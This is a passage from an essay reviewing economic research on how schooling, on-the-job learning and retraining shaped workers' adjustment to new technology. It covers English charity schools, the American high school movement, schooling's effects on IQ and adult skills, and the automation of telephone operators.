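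The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because one follows parishes over three centuries and the other compares counties at a single date. The economists suggest that people in steam counties were moving from farm labour into industry, which counted as a step up. That result depends partly on how occupations were graded. The 2016 version of the steam-engine paper classes a labourer as unskilled and a weaver as "lower-skilled", one grade higher. The registers date from years when handloom weavers were near their peak in number, many of them in Lancashire, so some of the "skilled" men living near steam engines were probably handloom weavers whose pay was collapsing. Using coal as a test also has a weakness, because coal brought mines as well as engines, and work in the mines kept boys out of school.

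### What the charity schools did

De Pleijt, Koschnick and Wallis (2026), in *Education and Skills during the First Industrial Revolution in England*, make a strong case that schooling mattered to the Industrial Revolution, though for a minority. Many historians have concluded from evidence like that above that it hardly mattered. The paper covers the decades before the factories, when wealthy donors founded many elementary schools. England had 314 endowed primary schools in 1675 and 1,352 in 1750. The share of men who could read and write rose from about a quarter in 1650 to half in 1750.

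The economists matched these schools to 350,000 apprenticeship contracts from 1711 to 1805. A prosperous parish might attract both schools and apprentices, so simply comparing parishes with and without schools would reveal little about the schools' effect. Instead, the economists compared parishes that received schools or teaching funds through donors' wills earlier with parishes that received them later. Donors might have chosen thriving parishes, but the timing of a bequest depended on when the donor died, which was unlikely to be related to local demand for apprentices.

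Fifteen to twenty years after a bequest for schooling, a parish had about 10 per cent more apprentices in trades that required reading, writing and arithmetic, such as carpenter, smith, millwright and clockmaker. The number in other trades did not change. Bequests that gave the poor money or food had no such effect, which suggests that the increase came from the teaching rather than from relief to family budgets.

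About 62 per cent of apprentices at the end of the period trained in parishes with an endowed elementary school or teaching fund, so the schools raised the national number of literate and numerate apprentices by roughly 0.62 × 10, or 6 per cent. The share of apprentices entering trades that required these skills grew by 20 to 30 per cent over the century, so the schools account for about a quarter of the change. This may be too low, since pupils who moved away to train do not count towards their own parish's figure. But a stricter test, confined to the first ten years after a bequest, found an effect of only 3 to 5 per cent. The contracts also exclude the roughly half of apprentices whose families did not pay a taxable fee.

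This is good evidence that schooling led to better work, but the schooling helped children of about fourteen who were choosing a first trade, not displaced adults. Many of these children entered the trades that built and repaired machinery, so the schools may have helped mechanize weaving more than they helped the weavers.

### Skill learned in the mill

Workers could also become skilled outside school and formal apprenticeship. James Bessen, in *More/Better Machines*, studied weavers in the United States and found that in 1902 they made more than 25 times as much cloth per hour as a century earlier. Over that time, weavers went from working one handloom each to looking after seven or eight power looms. Better machines were part of the reason, but Bessen attributes much of the saving in labour to knowledge and skill that the weavers acquired. How much they acquired depended on wages and prices.

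A person can learn to mind eight looms at once only by working in a mill. Grading jobs by title misses this kind of skill, because a weaver with ten years' practice has the same title as a beginner. Some of the deskilling in the British records may therefore have been temporary, lasting until mill hands had mastered the new machines. Bessen's evidence is American, though, and learning on the job helps only people who get the job. In Britain, mill jobs at first went to women and children, while most handloom weavers stayed out of the mills.

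### Two generations too late

State education came too late to help the weavers whom the power loom displaced, or their children. A weaver who was 20 in 1806 would have been 84 when Parliament passed the Elementary Education Act of 1870. His children would have been in their fifties or sixties, and most of his grandchildren would already have been at work. His great-grandchildren would have been the first in the family to benefit fully from compulsory schooling.

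Mass schooling also came too late to start the general recovery in wages, which began in the 1830s or 1840s. Britain already had plenty of schooling before 1870, paid for by churches, charities and parents, and in northern England about three in four men who married in 1841 could sign the register. But men's literacy had stagnated during the decades in which the factories spread, and it was lower in the industrial Midlands than in the farming counties of the south. If schooling had driven the recovery, one would expect literacy to have risen first.

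The case for education is stronger after 1850. Acemoglu and Johnson credit the later gains to new kinds of work in railways, heavy industry and offices, and to trade unions and a wider right to vote. Clerks, draughtsmen and repair mechanics needed to read and calculate, and wages grew fastest between 1860 and 1900, when schools were expanding. But school attendance became compulsory in 1880, and the first children affected started work later that decade, so compulsory schooling can have contributed only to the end of that growth. In the United States, by contrast, high schools spread at the same time as electric power.

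## Mass schooling in the twentieth century and what it added to people's abilities

In 1910 about 9 per cent of young Americans finished high school. By 1940 about half did, and the share enrolled had risen from 18 to 71 per cent, according to Goldin and Katz's *Mass Secondary Schooling and the State*. Historians call this the high school movement. In the same decades large companies were hiring large numbers of office clerks.

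### The high school movement

Local taxpayers in the United States paid for most of this schooling. Goldin and Katz (1999), in *Human Capital and Social Capital*, put the state and federal share of school spending in 1925 at only 16 per cent. About 130,000 local districts paid the rest. This was a large commitment, because four years of high school cost as much per pupil as the eight years before them.

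High schools also changed what they taught. Before 1900, many prepared pupils for particular colleges nearby or trained teachers for the lower grades. The high schools of the 1910s and 1920s trained most of their pupils "for life", which often meant for a job. The share of graduates who went on to further education fell from 49 per cent in 1910 to 25 per cent by 1933, because far more teenagers were entering high school, not because college had become less popular. Many graduates became typists, bookkeepers and secretaries, and the more technically advanced manufacturers also hired graduates.

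High schools account for about 70 per cent of the increase in American adults' years of education between 1900 and 1970, but they spread unevenly. In the Pacific states the graduation rate rose from about 10 per cent in 1910 to 60 per cent in 1935. The South stayed behind throughout, and both its white and Black teenagers graduated at lower rates than the nation as a whole.

European countries expanded secondary schooling decades later than the United States. Goldin, Katz and colleagues (2009) calculate in *Why the United States Led in Education* that by the mid-1950s the country was 35 years ahead of the United Kingdom in educational attainment. In 1962 only 15 per cent of British 17-year-olds were in school, according to *Egalitarianism and the Returns to Education during the Great Transformation*, while the American graduation rate was almost 70 per cent. These figures exaggerate the gap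 in skill, because many young Europeans learned a trade through an apprenticeship. But Europe was installing much the same machines as the United States, so the machines alone cannot explain why American teenagers stayed in school.

### Displacement, high returns or local wealth

Goldin and Katz describe a teenager's decision with a simple inequality. Someone who leaves school earns w₁ now and w₂ later. Someone who stays pays C for things like books and travel, earns nothing now, and earns E later. If r is the interest rate, staying on pays when

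(E − w₂) / (1 + r) > C + w₁

The left side is the gain in pay, discounted because it comes later. The right side is the cost of school plus the wages the teenager gives up. If machines displaced young workers, w₁ would fall. If employers wanted more clerks, E would rise. A town that opened a free high school would lower C, and family wealth would in effect lower r, since poor families could hardly borrow to keep a child in school.

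The gain in pay from attending high school was large. Data from Iowa's 1915 census, which unusually recorded both schooling and earnings, imply that each year of high school raised earnings by about 12 per cent. Ordinary office jobs paid about twice as much as the jobs open to people without a high school education. But that gap had existed since at least 1890, so high pay cannot by itself explain why the high school movement began around 1910. Nor can it explain why some states were ahead of others, because educated workers moved easily between states and office pay differed little among them.

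There is less evidence that displacement pushed teenagers into school. High schools did best in small towns and in farm states such as Iowa, Kansas and Nebraska, whereas displacement by machines should have made them spread fastest in factory districts. In 1910, when the average state's graduation rate was 8.8 per cent, a state with 10 percentage points more of its workers in manufacturing had a rate about 0.7 points lower. Factories seem to have kept teenagers out of school by offering them jobs. When those jobs disappeared in the Depression of the 1930s, New York and its neighbours closed much of their gap with the leading states. So losing entry-level work can send young people back to school, though in this case a slump, not machines, had destroyed the jobs. The share of workers in manufacturing is also a crude measure of displacement, since it misses anyone who lost farm work to a machine.

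Local wealth and politics explain the differences between states better. In 1928, a state with twice the wealth per person of another had a high school graduation rate about 6 percentage points higher, if the two were alike in the other factors Goldin and Katz measured. An extra car for every ten residents was associated with the same difference, which suggests that it helped to have many comfortable families rather than a few rich ones. Where wealth was unequal, the rich could use private schools and the poor could send their children to work, so neither group had much reason to vote for a public high school.

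Goldin and Katz think that people paid for the schooling of other families' children as a loan between generations. Older residents supported the young, who would do the same in their turn. In 1912–13, Iowa's school officials told landlords that a good school would help to sell a farm, and warned the childless that in old age they would have to rely on someone then in the public schools. Such appeals presumably worked best where people expected to stay and felt they had something in common. States with more Catholics, a rough marker of religious and ethnic division, had lower graduation rates. States with more people over 65 had higher rates in 1910, but their rates then grew more slowly, which fits the theory less well. None of these estimates is precise, because there are only 48 states to compare and many of their characteristics are closely related.

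Compulsory schooling laws did little to keep teenagers in high school. In 1917, thirty states set the leaving age at 16, but nearly all of them gave work permits to 14-year-olds, and no state required more than eight years of schooling for a permit.

Most likely, high pay for skilled work made families want high schools, while local wealth and cohesion determined which towns built them and when. Demand for skill in the United States had been strong for at least twenty years before the high school movement began, which counts against the popular assumption that schooling follows once machines raise that demand.

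### Mass college and the slowdown

Autor and colleagues show that Americans born in 1876 had an average of 7.3 years of schooling by the age of 30, while those born in 1951 had 13.2. Over the next 36 birth cohorts the average rose by only 1.1 years, to 14.3 for people born in 1987. The increase slowed from about 0.8 years a decade to 0.3.

High schools had made mass college possible. The G.I. Bill of 1944, which paid for veterans' education, could take effect at once because so many young men already had a high school diploma. Historians first thought the bill sent few extra men to college, but Marcus Stanley later compared men by year of birth and found that it increased the number of college graduates.

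The later slowdown was not inevitable. In the Kansas City Fed's *General Discussion* of the Jackson Hole talks, Katz said that Canada had similar changes in technology but kept expanding college, and inequality did not grow as much there. Tiff Macklem, the governor of the Bank of Canada, added that college costs less in Canada. The United States also added many college places, but mostly at less selective colleges, which Katz called expansion "on the cheap". Elite state and private universities admit about as many students as they did thirty or forty years ago, although the population has grown.

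### Mass expertise and elite expertise

These places matter more if Katz is right that factories and their offices needed mass expertise, while computers shifted demand to elite expertise. Mass expertise consisted largely of reading instructions, keeping records and calculating, so an ordinary high school could teach it to most teenagers.

Computers took over many of those tasks, but they could not negotiate a merger or comfort a patient, and they were poor at manual work such as cleaning. Demand for workers therefore held up better at the top and bottom of the pay scale than in the middle. A girl who learned bookkeeping at high school in 1920 could expect to retire before a computer took over the work, but by 1970 a girl learning it could no longer expect that.

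The scheme is a broad outline, and some of the history does not fit it neatly. Clerks' pay had been pulling ahead since the 1820s, long before the high school movement. Katz calls the years since 2000 "a puzzle" in his own slides, because growth in demand for purely analytical skills slowed while demand for people who combine them with social skills increased. But the distinction between mass and elite expertise helps explain why it was harder for schools to respond to computers than to factories. A small town could hire a few teachers and offer mass expertise to all its teenagers. Elite expertise takes years of further study and often practice at work, and it is less clear that most people can acquire it.

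### Does schooling make people more able?

People who already score well on tests tend to stay in school longer, which makes it hard to tell how much schooling itself adds. *How much does education improve intelligence?* (Ritchie and Tucker-Drob, 2018) combined results from 28 studies covering more than 600,000 people. The studies used three methods to separate the effect of schooling from the ability people started with. The average IQ is 100, and about two-thirds of people score between 85 and 115.

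| Comparison | Average age at the later test | Gain per extra year of school |
|---|---|---|
| People with similar scores when young who then had more or less schooling | 63 | 1.2 IQ points |
| People who grew up before and after a change in schooling policy | 48 | 2.1 IQ points |
| Children born just before and just after the cut-off date for starting school | 10 | 5.2 IQ points |

The 5.2-point estimate for children is the least relevant to adult workers, because many of those tests covered material the children had just learned and nobody checked whether the gain lasted into adulthood. The estimated gains for adults are smaller but persist into old age. In the policy studies, the effect was no weaker at age 71 than at 18. In the studies that compared people with similar early scores, it fell from about 2.2 points at 18 to 0.5 at 83, and even these estimates may partly reflect initial ability,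 because a single childhood test measures ability imperfectly.

If each year of schooling added the same amount to test scores, the 5.9 extra years that Americans gained between the 1876 and 1951 cohorts would have raised the average score by about 7 to 12 points. However, Ritchie and Tucker-Drob know of no rigorous study of whether the gains add up or level off. They also could not tell whether schooling improves general reasoning ability or only the skills that the tests measure.

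The clearest single case is Norway, which raised compulsory schooling from seven years to nine between 1955 and 1972. Municipalities made the change in different years, so Brinch and Galloway, in *Schooling in adolescence raises IQ scores*, could compare those that had switched with those that had not. They used army test scores from 107,223 men aged about 19. The reform raised average schooling by only 0.163 years, because many boys already stayed on, and raised the average IQ score by 0.603 points. This works out to 3.7 IQ points for each extra year of schooling. When they repeated the analysis with false reform dates two years earlier or later, the effect disappeared, as expected if the reform caused the gain.

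The figure of 3.7 is right only if the reform worked solely by keeping boys in school for longer. But it also replaced a mix of academic and practical schools with a standard curriculum, which affected boys who would have stayed on anyway. If the new curriculum had raised everyone's score by just 0.3 points, the effect of an extra year would be 1.9 points, about half as large. Either way, the reform raised teenagers' scores, although researchers have often argued that only early childhood matters.

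Cappellari, Checchi and Ovidi (2026), in *Schooling and adult cognitive skills*, studied reforms in 21 European countries and tested skills closer to those people use at work. An extra year of schooling raised adults' literacy and numeracy by about 0.2 standard deviations, equivalent to 3 points on an IQ scale. Finishing college had about twice the effect of an average extra year. People with more schooling also got jobs in which they read, calculated and learned more, and the economists think this work maintained and increased their skills. If so, part of the apparent effect of schooling comes from the jobs it leads to, and people who lose those jobs may also lose some of their skills.

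### Rising scores, then falling ones

Average IQ scores rose in many countries during the twentieth century. Psychologists call this the Flynn effect, after James Flynn, who documented it in 14 countries in 1987. Norwegian scores rose about 1.6 points between men born in 1950 and those born in 1958, and Brinch and Galloway attribute more than a third of that rise to the school reform.

In Norway, the rise in men's scores ended with those born in the mid-1970s, and scores fell among those born later. In 2018 Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg found the same decline between older and younger brothers, so a change in which families had children cannot explain it. Young Norwegians were not getting less schooling in those years, so whatever caused the decline, time in school was not enough to prevent it.

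The OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, tests the literacy and numeracy of adults aged 16 to 65. Its *How adults’ proficiency in key information-processing skills has changed* compares results from 2022–23 with those from about a decade earlier in 27 countries and regions. Literacy improved in only two, Finland and Denmark, and fell in 11. Numeracy rose in eight and fell in seven. Americans' average score fell by 12 points in literacy, to 258 on a 500-point scale, and by 7 in numeracy, to 249, according to the OECD's *Survey of Adult Skills 2023 Insights and Interpretations* (2024). The share of American workers with degrees grew over the same period.

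Literacy also fell among graduates in 13 countries. Sorting may explain part of this. When people who would once have stopped at high school go to college, they can lower the average for college graduates, and their absence can lower the average for high school graduates, even if nobody's skills have changed. But sorting cannot lower a whole country's average. Ageing and immigration may have done so in some places. The test also moved from laptops and paper to tablets and included more digital texts. The OECD allowed for some of the resulting uncertainty and still concludes that rising attainment did not make up for the loss of skill. Generative AI can hardly be responsible, since ChatGPT appeared only in November 2022.

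The losses were largest among the least skilled adults. In most countries, the weakest tenth of adults became worse at reading while the best tenth improved, according to the OECD's *Adult skills in literacy and numeracy declining or stagnating* (2024). The gaps between the strongest and weakest adults were widest in the United States and Singapore. Better scores at the top do little to raise the cognitive ceiling, because it depends on ordinary workers.

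### The signalling objection

Even if schooling raises test scores, employers might pay graduates more for another reason. In 1973 the economist Michael Spence showed that education could raise a person's pay without teaching anything useful. In his example, some workers produce 2 units of output and others produce 1, and employers cannot tell them apart when hiring. An amount of schooling y costs the less productive workers y but the more productive workers only y/2, because they find it easier.

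Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with at least a certain amount of schooling, y*, and 1 to everyone else. If y* is between 1 and 2, only the more productive workers go to school, because the extra pay of 1 is more than schooling costs them (y*/2) but less than it costs the less productive workers (y*). Employers find that graduates are better workers and keep paying them twice as much, although school has taught them nothing. If employers raise y* from 1.1 to 1.9, students spend more on schooling and the economy produces no more.

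Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University, argued in *The Case against Education* (2018) that signalling accounts for about 80 per cent of the financial return to schooling. He points out that the final year of a degree raises pay much more than earlier years do, though students surely do not learn that much more in it. He also argues that people forget most of what they study and use little of it at work. If Caplan is right, the expansion of schooling mostly changed which workers got the good jobs. That would also mean that many clerks in 1930 could have done their work without a high school diploma, and that more degrees would not help a country adapt to new machines.

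The school reforms show that people who stay in school longer gain skill, which rules out the extreme version of the theory, in which school teaches nothing. They don't settle Caplan's claim, which is about pay. Employers may be paying for something other than a few extra IQ points, and Ritchie and Tucker-Drob found no study that had tested whether the points people gain from schooling improve their lives at work.

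A better reply to the signalling argument is that the college premium grows with age, according to work by David Deming that Cappellari and colleagues cite. If the premium came only from signalling, it should shrink as employers learn what workers can do. Its growth fits the view that graduates have more skill or learn faster. It also fits a mixed account in which the degree gets someone a demanding first job and the job then builds the skill. Cappellari and colleagues accept that this kind of signalling may help explain why finishing college has such a large effect on skills.

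Direct tests of adults' skills partly support both sides. In the OECD's *PIAAC. Proficiency in key information-processing skills among adults*, people with strong skills and few qualifications often do better in life than more educated people with weak skills, so employers do not seem to go by certificates alone. Yet 40 per cent of college-educated adults in OECD countries fall short of the level at which people can interpret and evaluate long or complex texts, so a degree is an unreliable guide to even fairly basic skills. The evidence as a whole makes it hard to believe that signalling explains nearly all of the return to education, but nobody has a firm estimate of its share. There is stronger evidence that schooling raised literacy and numeracy, which mass expertise required, than that it can give most people elite expertise.

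### How much further attainment could rise

College may have little room to expand if most people with the ability to benefit already go. The returns for students who barely get in suggest that more people could benefit, at least from good colleges. Katz told the Kansas City Fed meeting that students who barely get into a state research university still gain a great deal, while pay has been falling among the lowest-earning college graduates. Weaker teaching at the colleges that expanded most could explain this contrast, but so could weaker students.

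Differences between countries also suggest that innate ability does not yet limit what schooling can achieve. In Finland and Japan more than 80 per cent of college-educated adults reach a reading level that only 60 per cent reach in the average OECD country. This gap is more likely to come from schooling than from innate ability, so other countries could probably get more out of the years their students already spend in class.

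Cost and time are firmer limits. If schooling had kept growing at its earlier pace, the average American born in 1987 would have had 16 years, enough for a bachelor's degree. The average American born in 2025 would need 19 years and start work at about 25. Each added year also costs more than the last, because a 22-year-old gives up much higher wages than a 14-year-old and has fewer working years to earn them back. Starting earlier may be cheaper. In the European reforms, Cappellari and colleagues found that expanding preschool raised adult skills by 0.3 standard deviations for each extra year of schooling, twice as much as expanding secondary education. Those gains take about twenty years to reach the labour market.

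## Who adjusted: the displaced workers or the next generation

People get most of their schooling before they choose an occupation, so it can help new workers more than those already in a job. To see how each group fares, researchers need a case where a machine replaced a well-defined job at a known date, and records that follow the same people for years afterwards. The automation of American telephone exchanges meets both conditions unusually well.

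### The telephone operators

In 1920 most Americans who made a phone call first spoke to an operator, who connected them by plugging a wire into a switchboard. AT&T, which ran most of the network, was the country's largest employer, and about half of its workers were operators. Nearly all the operators were white women born in the United States, and most were under 26. The work was tiring, and up to 40 per cent of operators left each year. As a result, about one in seven white women born in the United States around 1900 worked as an operator at some point.

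Dial telephones let callers connect their own calls. AT&T began installing them in 1919, and by 1940 they made up 60 per cent of its telephones. Preparing an exchange took two or three years, but the switch itself took a few minutes. *Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) found that the number of young operators in a city fell by 50 to 80 per cent immediately after the switch. The jobs that remained, such as connecting long-distance calls, went mostly to older and more experienced women.

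Similar cities often switched years apart. Lawrence, Massachusetts, changed to dial telephones in 1924, but Lowell, a similar factory town ten miles away, did not until 1939. Feigenbaum and Gross compared 261 cities that had switched by 1940 with nearly 2,600 that had not, all with populations of 100,000 or less. Larger cities tended to switch earlier, because manual networks became harder to run as they grew, so the economists adjusted for city size. Before the switch, young women's employment had followed similar paths in both groups.

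### The young women who came next

Women who reached working age after the switch were about as likely to have a job as those who reached it before. The share of white American-born women aged 16 to 25 who worked as operators fell by 0.66 percentage points, while the share with any job rose by 0.03 points. The second estimate is imprecise, with a margin of error from a fall of 0.8 points to a rise of 0.9, so it does not quite rule out that nothing replaced the lost jobs. But other occupations grew at the same time, which makes that unlikely.

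| Change in share of working women, percentage points | Aged 16–20 | Aged 21–25 |
|---|---|---|
| Telephone operators | −1.88 | −1.16 |
| Typists, stenographers and secretaries | +0.49 | +0.55 |
| Restaurant workers | +1.20 | +0.44 |

Typing paid about as much as operating a switchboard, and restaurant work paid less. Women in their early twenties therefore lost little, but many teenagers ended up in worse jobs than they might otherwise have had. The typical pay of the occupations 16- to 20-year-olds worked in fell by about 2 per cent.

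The next cohort found other work, but not more demanding work. The loss of these jobs did not noticeably change how many young women stayed in school. The high school movement was making later cohorts better educated regardless of the dial telephone. A comparison between cities leaves out anything that changed everywhere at once, so it cannot show whether the general rise in schooling made it easier for these women to become typists. It probably did, since typists need to be able to spell.

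Feigenbaum and Gross also looked for the source of the new jobs, and found that most of the extra secretarial jobs were in local industries that had not employed secretaries before. A doctor, for instance, might have wanted a stenographer to take notes but been unable to hire one while the telephone company was recruiting so many young women. Dial telephones did not create the new jobs by making other businesses more productive, since they saved less than an hour and a half a year per business telephone, and telephone charges usually went up. Young white women do not seem to have pushed out other workers either, since their share of typing and restaurant jobs did not grow.

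This is some of the best evidence for the second link of the argument, that employers find new work for people when a machine takes over the old work. The evidence is still indirect, because the first census to record wages was in 1940 and the wage estimates cannot rule out a rise or fall of 10 per cent. Whether new work appeared also depended on the local economy. In the cities that the Depression hit hardest, young women's employment did fall after the switch, and the recovery was weaker in factory towns, where industry mostly hired men.

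### The operators who lost their jobs

Following the operators themselves was harder, because many changed their names when they married. Feigenbaum and Gross used family trees on the genealogy site FamilySearch, whose users had attached census records to their ancestors. This let them trace about 27,000 operators from one census to the next, ten years later. They compared these operators with neighbours who also had jobs and were similar in age, race and family circumstances. The effect of the dial telephone is then a difference between two differences:

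effect = (operators − neighbours in cities that switched) − (operators − neighbours in cities that did not)

Comparing operators with their neighbours removes the effect of the local economy. Subtracting the same comparison for other cities also removes the usual differences between operators and their neighbours.

| Age at the first census | Effect on still being an operator ten years later, percentage points | Effect on being in paid work ten years later, percentage points |
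|---|---|---|
| 16–20 | −5.0 | −2.8 |
| 21–25 | −8.3 | −3.2 |
| 26 and over | −12.0 | −7.5 |

The effects on employment for the two younger groups are small enough to be due to chance. Many young operators would have left to marry within ten years anyway. Women over 25 were more likely to have made a career of the job, and automation hurt them much more. For every 12 who were no longer operators because of the switch, seven to eight fewer women were in paid work.

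In cities that automated, operators who still had jobs ten years later were in occupations that typically paid about 5 per cent less than those of women who had been operators in cities that kept their switchboards. The latter group's occupations paid about 8 per cent more than their neighbours' occupations, so automation removed most of this advantage. The figures use the typical pay of each occupation, so they do not capture pay cuts among women who stayed in the same kind of work.

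In a government survey from the time, the Women's Bureau questioned 78 displaced operators in two cities. A year after the switch, 51 of them had jobs, 18 with the telephone company. Many had been unemployed for part of the year and were earning less than before.

A city could therefore recover while its former operators did not. The handloom weavers had fared much worse, but they had little schooling. According to a 1946 government report, telephone companies expected applicants to have finished high school, and Feigenbaum and Gross think that most of the requirements it lists had applied since 1910. If so, the older operators were better educated than most women their age, but this did not protect them.

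### When change has to wait for new workers

Young women could quickly become typists or waitresses, but some new work is much harder to move into. *Fast and Slow Technological Transitions* (Adão, Beraja and Pandalai-Nayar, 2024) compares how American men moved into the occupations that benefited from electricity and assembly lines in factories after 1900, and from information and communication technology (ICT), mainly computers and the internet, after 1980. The paper counts an occupation as more exposed to the first wave of technology if more of its workers were in manufacturing, and to the second if they were in industries that spent more on ICT.

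| | Factory technology, 1900–40 | ICT, 1980–2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Employment in exposed occupations | Grew quickly from 1900 to 1920 | Grew only after 2000 |
| Relative pay | Changed little | Rose in the 1980s, then slowly fell back |
| Response of workers under 30 | 21 per cent larger than that of older workers | 124 per cent larger than that of older workers |

After 1900, both young and older men moved into the growing occupations. After 1980, employers offered higher pay for ICT-intensive work, but older workers hardly moved into it, and employment in it grew only as younger people entered.

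Adão and colleagues explain the contrast with a model in which two things determine how much labour a generation supplies to the favoured work:

x = ηω + ψq

Here x is the generation's employment in that work relative to other work, ω is the current relative pay, and q is the value of that relative pay over a whole career, as expected when the generation started work. All three are log changes. The parameter η measures how readily people switch jobs when pay changes, and ψ measures how strongly entrants respond when they choose what to learn. Incumbents chose their skills before the technology arrived, so they can respond only by switching jobs (η), while entrants can also change what they learn (ψ).

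Suppose an innovation makes employers want 20 per cent more labour in the favoured work at current pay, and each 1 per cent rise in relative pay reduces the amount they want by 3 per cent, the value the economists use. If η is 3, relative pay rises by 20/(3 + 3), or 3.3 per cent, and relative employment rises at once by 10 per cent. If η is 0, no incumbent switches, so relative pay rises by 20/3, or 6.7 per cent, and relative employment does not change until new workers arrive.

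The larger rise in pay encourages more young people to learn the new skills, and the pay gap slowly narrows again as they enter the workforce. In the model, one worker in 36 leaves the workforce each year, so replacing half of it takes about 25 years.

Adão and colleagues argue that η is low when the new work differs greatly from the old. They measured the difference between two occupations as

distance = Σ s ln(s/s′)

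where s and s′ are the shares of manual, routine and cognitive tasks in the two occupations. Take a job that is 60 per cent manual, 30 per cent routine and 10 per cent cognitive. Its distance from a job with shares of 50, 40 and 10 per cent is only 0.02, but its distance from a job with shares of 10, 20 and 70 per cent is 1.0. By this measure, the occupations that gained from ICT were unusually far from other work, whereas those that gained from factory technology were not. A farm labourer in 1900 could learn to work on an assembly line more easily than a machinist in 1980 could become a scientist or a manager.

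Adão and colleagues argue against the explanation that computers simply spread more slowly than factory machinery. If that were the reason, they say, demand for ICT-intensive work would also have grown slowly, and pay would not have jumped decades before employment grew. This is a good argument, but it does not prove that differences in skill kept older workers from moving. The economists had to use modern descriptions of occupations to measure tasks in 1900 because they lacked earlier data. They also set η at zero for the ICT period because older workers had barely moved, so the model was bound to match that fact. They acknowledge that they have not shown whether task distance accounts for the whole difference between the periods.

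With η at zero, people already working in 1980 could expect about half of the eventual shift in employment to come after they retired. If the same were true of a technology that also destroyed jobs, a worker displaced at 45 would retire before the economy had finished adjusting.

### How young people prepared for the new work

In Germany, where many young people train for a particular occupation through large vocational programmes, Adão and colleagues found that the number of young trainees grew faster in occupations with more exposure to ICT. Young people's employment in those occupations increased by a similar amount. This suggests that young people responded by choosing different training, which a count of years in school would not show.

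This evidence concerns computers in general. For industrial robots, Feigenbaum and Gross cite Anders Humlum's finding that the effects on workers' welfare were concentrated among older displaced workers. That matches the difference by age among the telephone operators, but it does not show whether robots led young people to choose more or different schooling.

Schooling seems to have helped start the move out of farming as well as preparing people for it. Porzio, Rossi and Santangelo (2022), in *The Human Side of Structural Transformation*, found that new cohorts entering the labour market accounted for nearly half of the worldwide decline in agricultural employment. An earlier version of the research, Porzio and Santangelo's *Does Schooling Cause Structural Transformation?*, used records of individuals in 49 countries and found that as schooling rose, workers' comparative advantage moved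 away from farming. The skills that young people gained were worth more in other jobs, so fewer wanted to stay on the farm.

Comparing older and younger people could be misleading, because cohorts differ in many ways besides schooling. Porzio and colleagues therefore collected data on policy reforms, which supported the view that the differences between cohorts came from human capital. If prices and wages had stayed the same, the growth of human capital would explain 40 per cent of the decline in farm employment. When prices and wages can respond, the figure falls to about 20 per cent. As educated young people leave farming, farm labour becomes scarcer and better paid, which gives some others a reason to stay.

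Some young people left farming because school had given them better options, whether or not a machine had taken over their parents' work. This reverses part of the usual story, in which machines drive people off the land and schools then prepare them for other work. But schooling accounts for only about a fifth of the decline in farm employment, and new cohorts for less than half, so many older people must have left farming too.

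### What a declining occupation costs its workers

Workers' average loss can be fairly small when their occupation declines slowly. In *Individual Consequences of Occupational Decline*, Edin, Evans and colleagues (2022) followed Swedes who were aged 25 to 36 and in work in 1985. They used American data to identify occupations in which employment later fell by at least a quarter, such as typist, telephone operator and welder, and matched these to Swedish jobs. They compared people in declining occupations with others of the same sex and of similar age, education, earnings and location. Army test scores, available for some of the men, showed that the two groups also had similar cognitive skills once the economists adjusted for these characteristics.

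Between 1986 and 2013, people who had started in declining occupations earned 5 per cent less in total than similar people in other occupations, and spent 2 per cent less time in work. Compared with people in similar occupations and industries, they earned only about 2 per cent less. Over 28 years, a loss of 2 to 5 per cent amounts to between about half a year and 17 months of average pay.

People who had been in the lowest-paid third of their occupation in 1985 lost much more, 8 to 11 per cent, or between two and three years' pay. This is the opposite of what the simplest economic theory predicts. If typists could move freely into jobs as cashiers, the best typists would lose most when typing declined, because few of them would also be among the best cashiers. Edin and colleagues think the lowest-paid lost more because changing jobs is costly and more able people find new work faster. Unemployment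 accounted for about a third of the lost working time, and retraining for just under a tenth.

These losses are relative to other workers. Median real wages in Sweden grew by about 1.8 per cent a year, so many people in declining occupations probably still became better off. Sweden has strong unions and spends a lot to help displaced workers find jobs. The same economists found similarly modest average losses in the United States, though with less precise data.

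The Swedish results are more encouraging than those for the telephone operators, but they concern slower change. An employer with thirty years to cut its typing staff can stop hiring and wait for people to retire, whereas a telephone exchange switched over in minutes. The main Swedish estimates also leave out people who were over 36 in 1985, because many of them would have retired before the study ended. Edin and colleagues studied middle-aged workers separately and found that occupational decline led them to retire slightly earlier.

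### Losses in occupations that grow

Workers already in an occupation can lose out even when it does not decline. In *Technology and Labor Displacement*, Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2023) linked patents to individual workers' earnings and separated labour-saving technologies from labour-augmenting ones, a distinction similar to Frey's between replacing and enabling technologies. Labour-saving technologies were associated with lower earnings and more job loss for all kinds of workers in the occupations they affected. Labour-augmenting technologies raised an occupation's employment and total pay, but older and highly paid workers in it tended to lose out.

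Kogan and colleagues attribute this to skills that are specific to one generation of a technology. When an engineering office replaces drawing boards with computers, it may win more business and hire more draughtsmen. But someone with twenty years' practice in drawing by hand loses much of their advantage over a newcomer who has learned the software. The growth in the occupation's employment and pay would then hide that person's loss.

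This seems to conflict with the Swedish finding that the lowest-paid workers lost most, probably because the two groups of workers faced different problems. People in a declining occupation need to find other work, which is hardest for the weakest workers. In a growing occupation that adopts new tools, workers can often stay, but experienced workers have more skills that can become outdated.

Outdated skills also make it harder to recover from losing a job. Braxton and Taska (2023), in *Technological Change and the Consequences of Job Loss*, attribute 45 per cent of the fall in American workers' earnings after job loss to technological change. They measured technological change by the growth in computer and software requirements in each occupation's online job adverts. According to the summary *Technological change and the consequences of job loss*, they compared this growth between 2007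 and 2017 with the earnings of people who had lost jobs through no fault of their own. Earnings fell most for people from the occupations where requirements grew fastest.

Many of these workers lost their jobs for reasons other than automation. An office administrator might be laid off because the firm closed, then find that new jobs in the same occupation require software the old firm never used. Braxton and Taska found that people without the necessary skills moved to lower-paid occupations where they could still use the skills they had.

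Whatever raises an occupation's software requirements may also lower its workers' pay in other ways, so the pattern in the adverts does not by itself prove that missing skills caused the losses. But people who switched out of the fastest-changing occupations account for the pattern, as one would expect if they could no longer do the new jobs. Braxton and Taska conclude that policies to encourage retraining during unemployment may be worthwhile. Such retraining would have to teach displaced adults the new skills quickly enough for them to return to their old occupations.

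## What retraining has done for displaced adults

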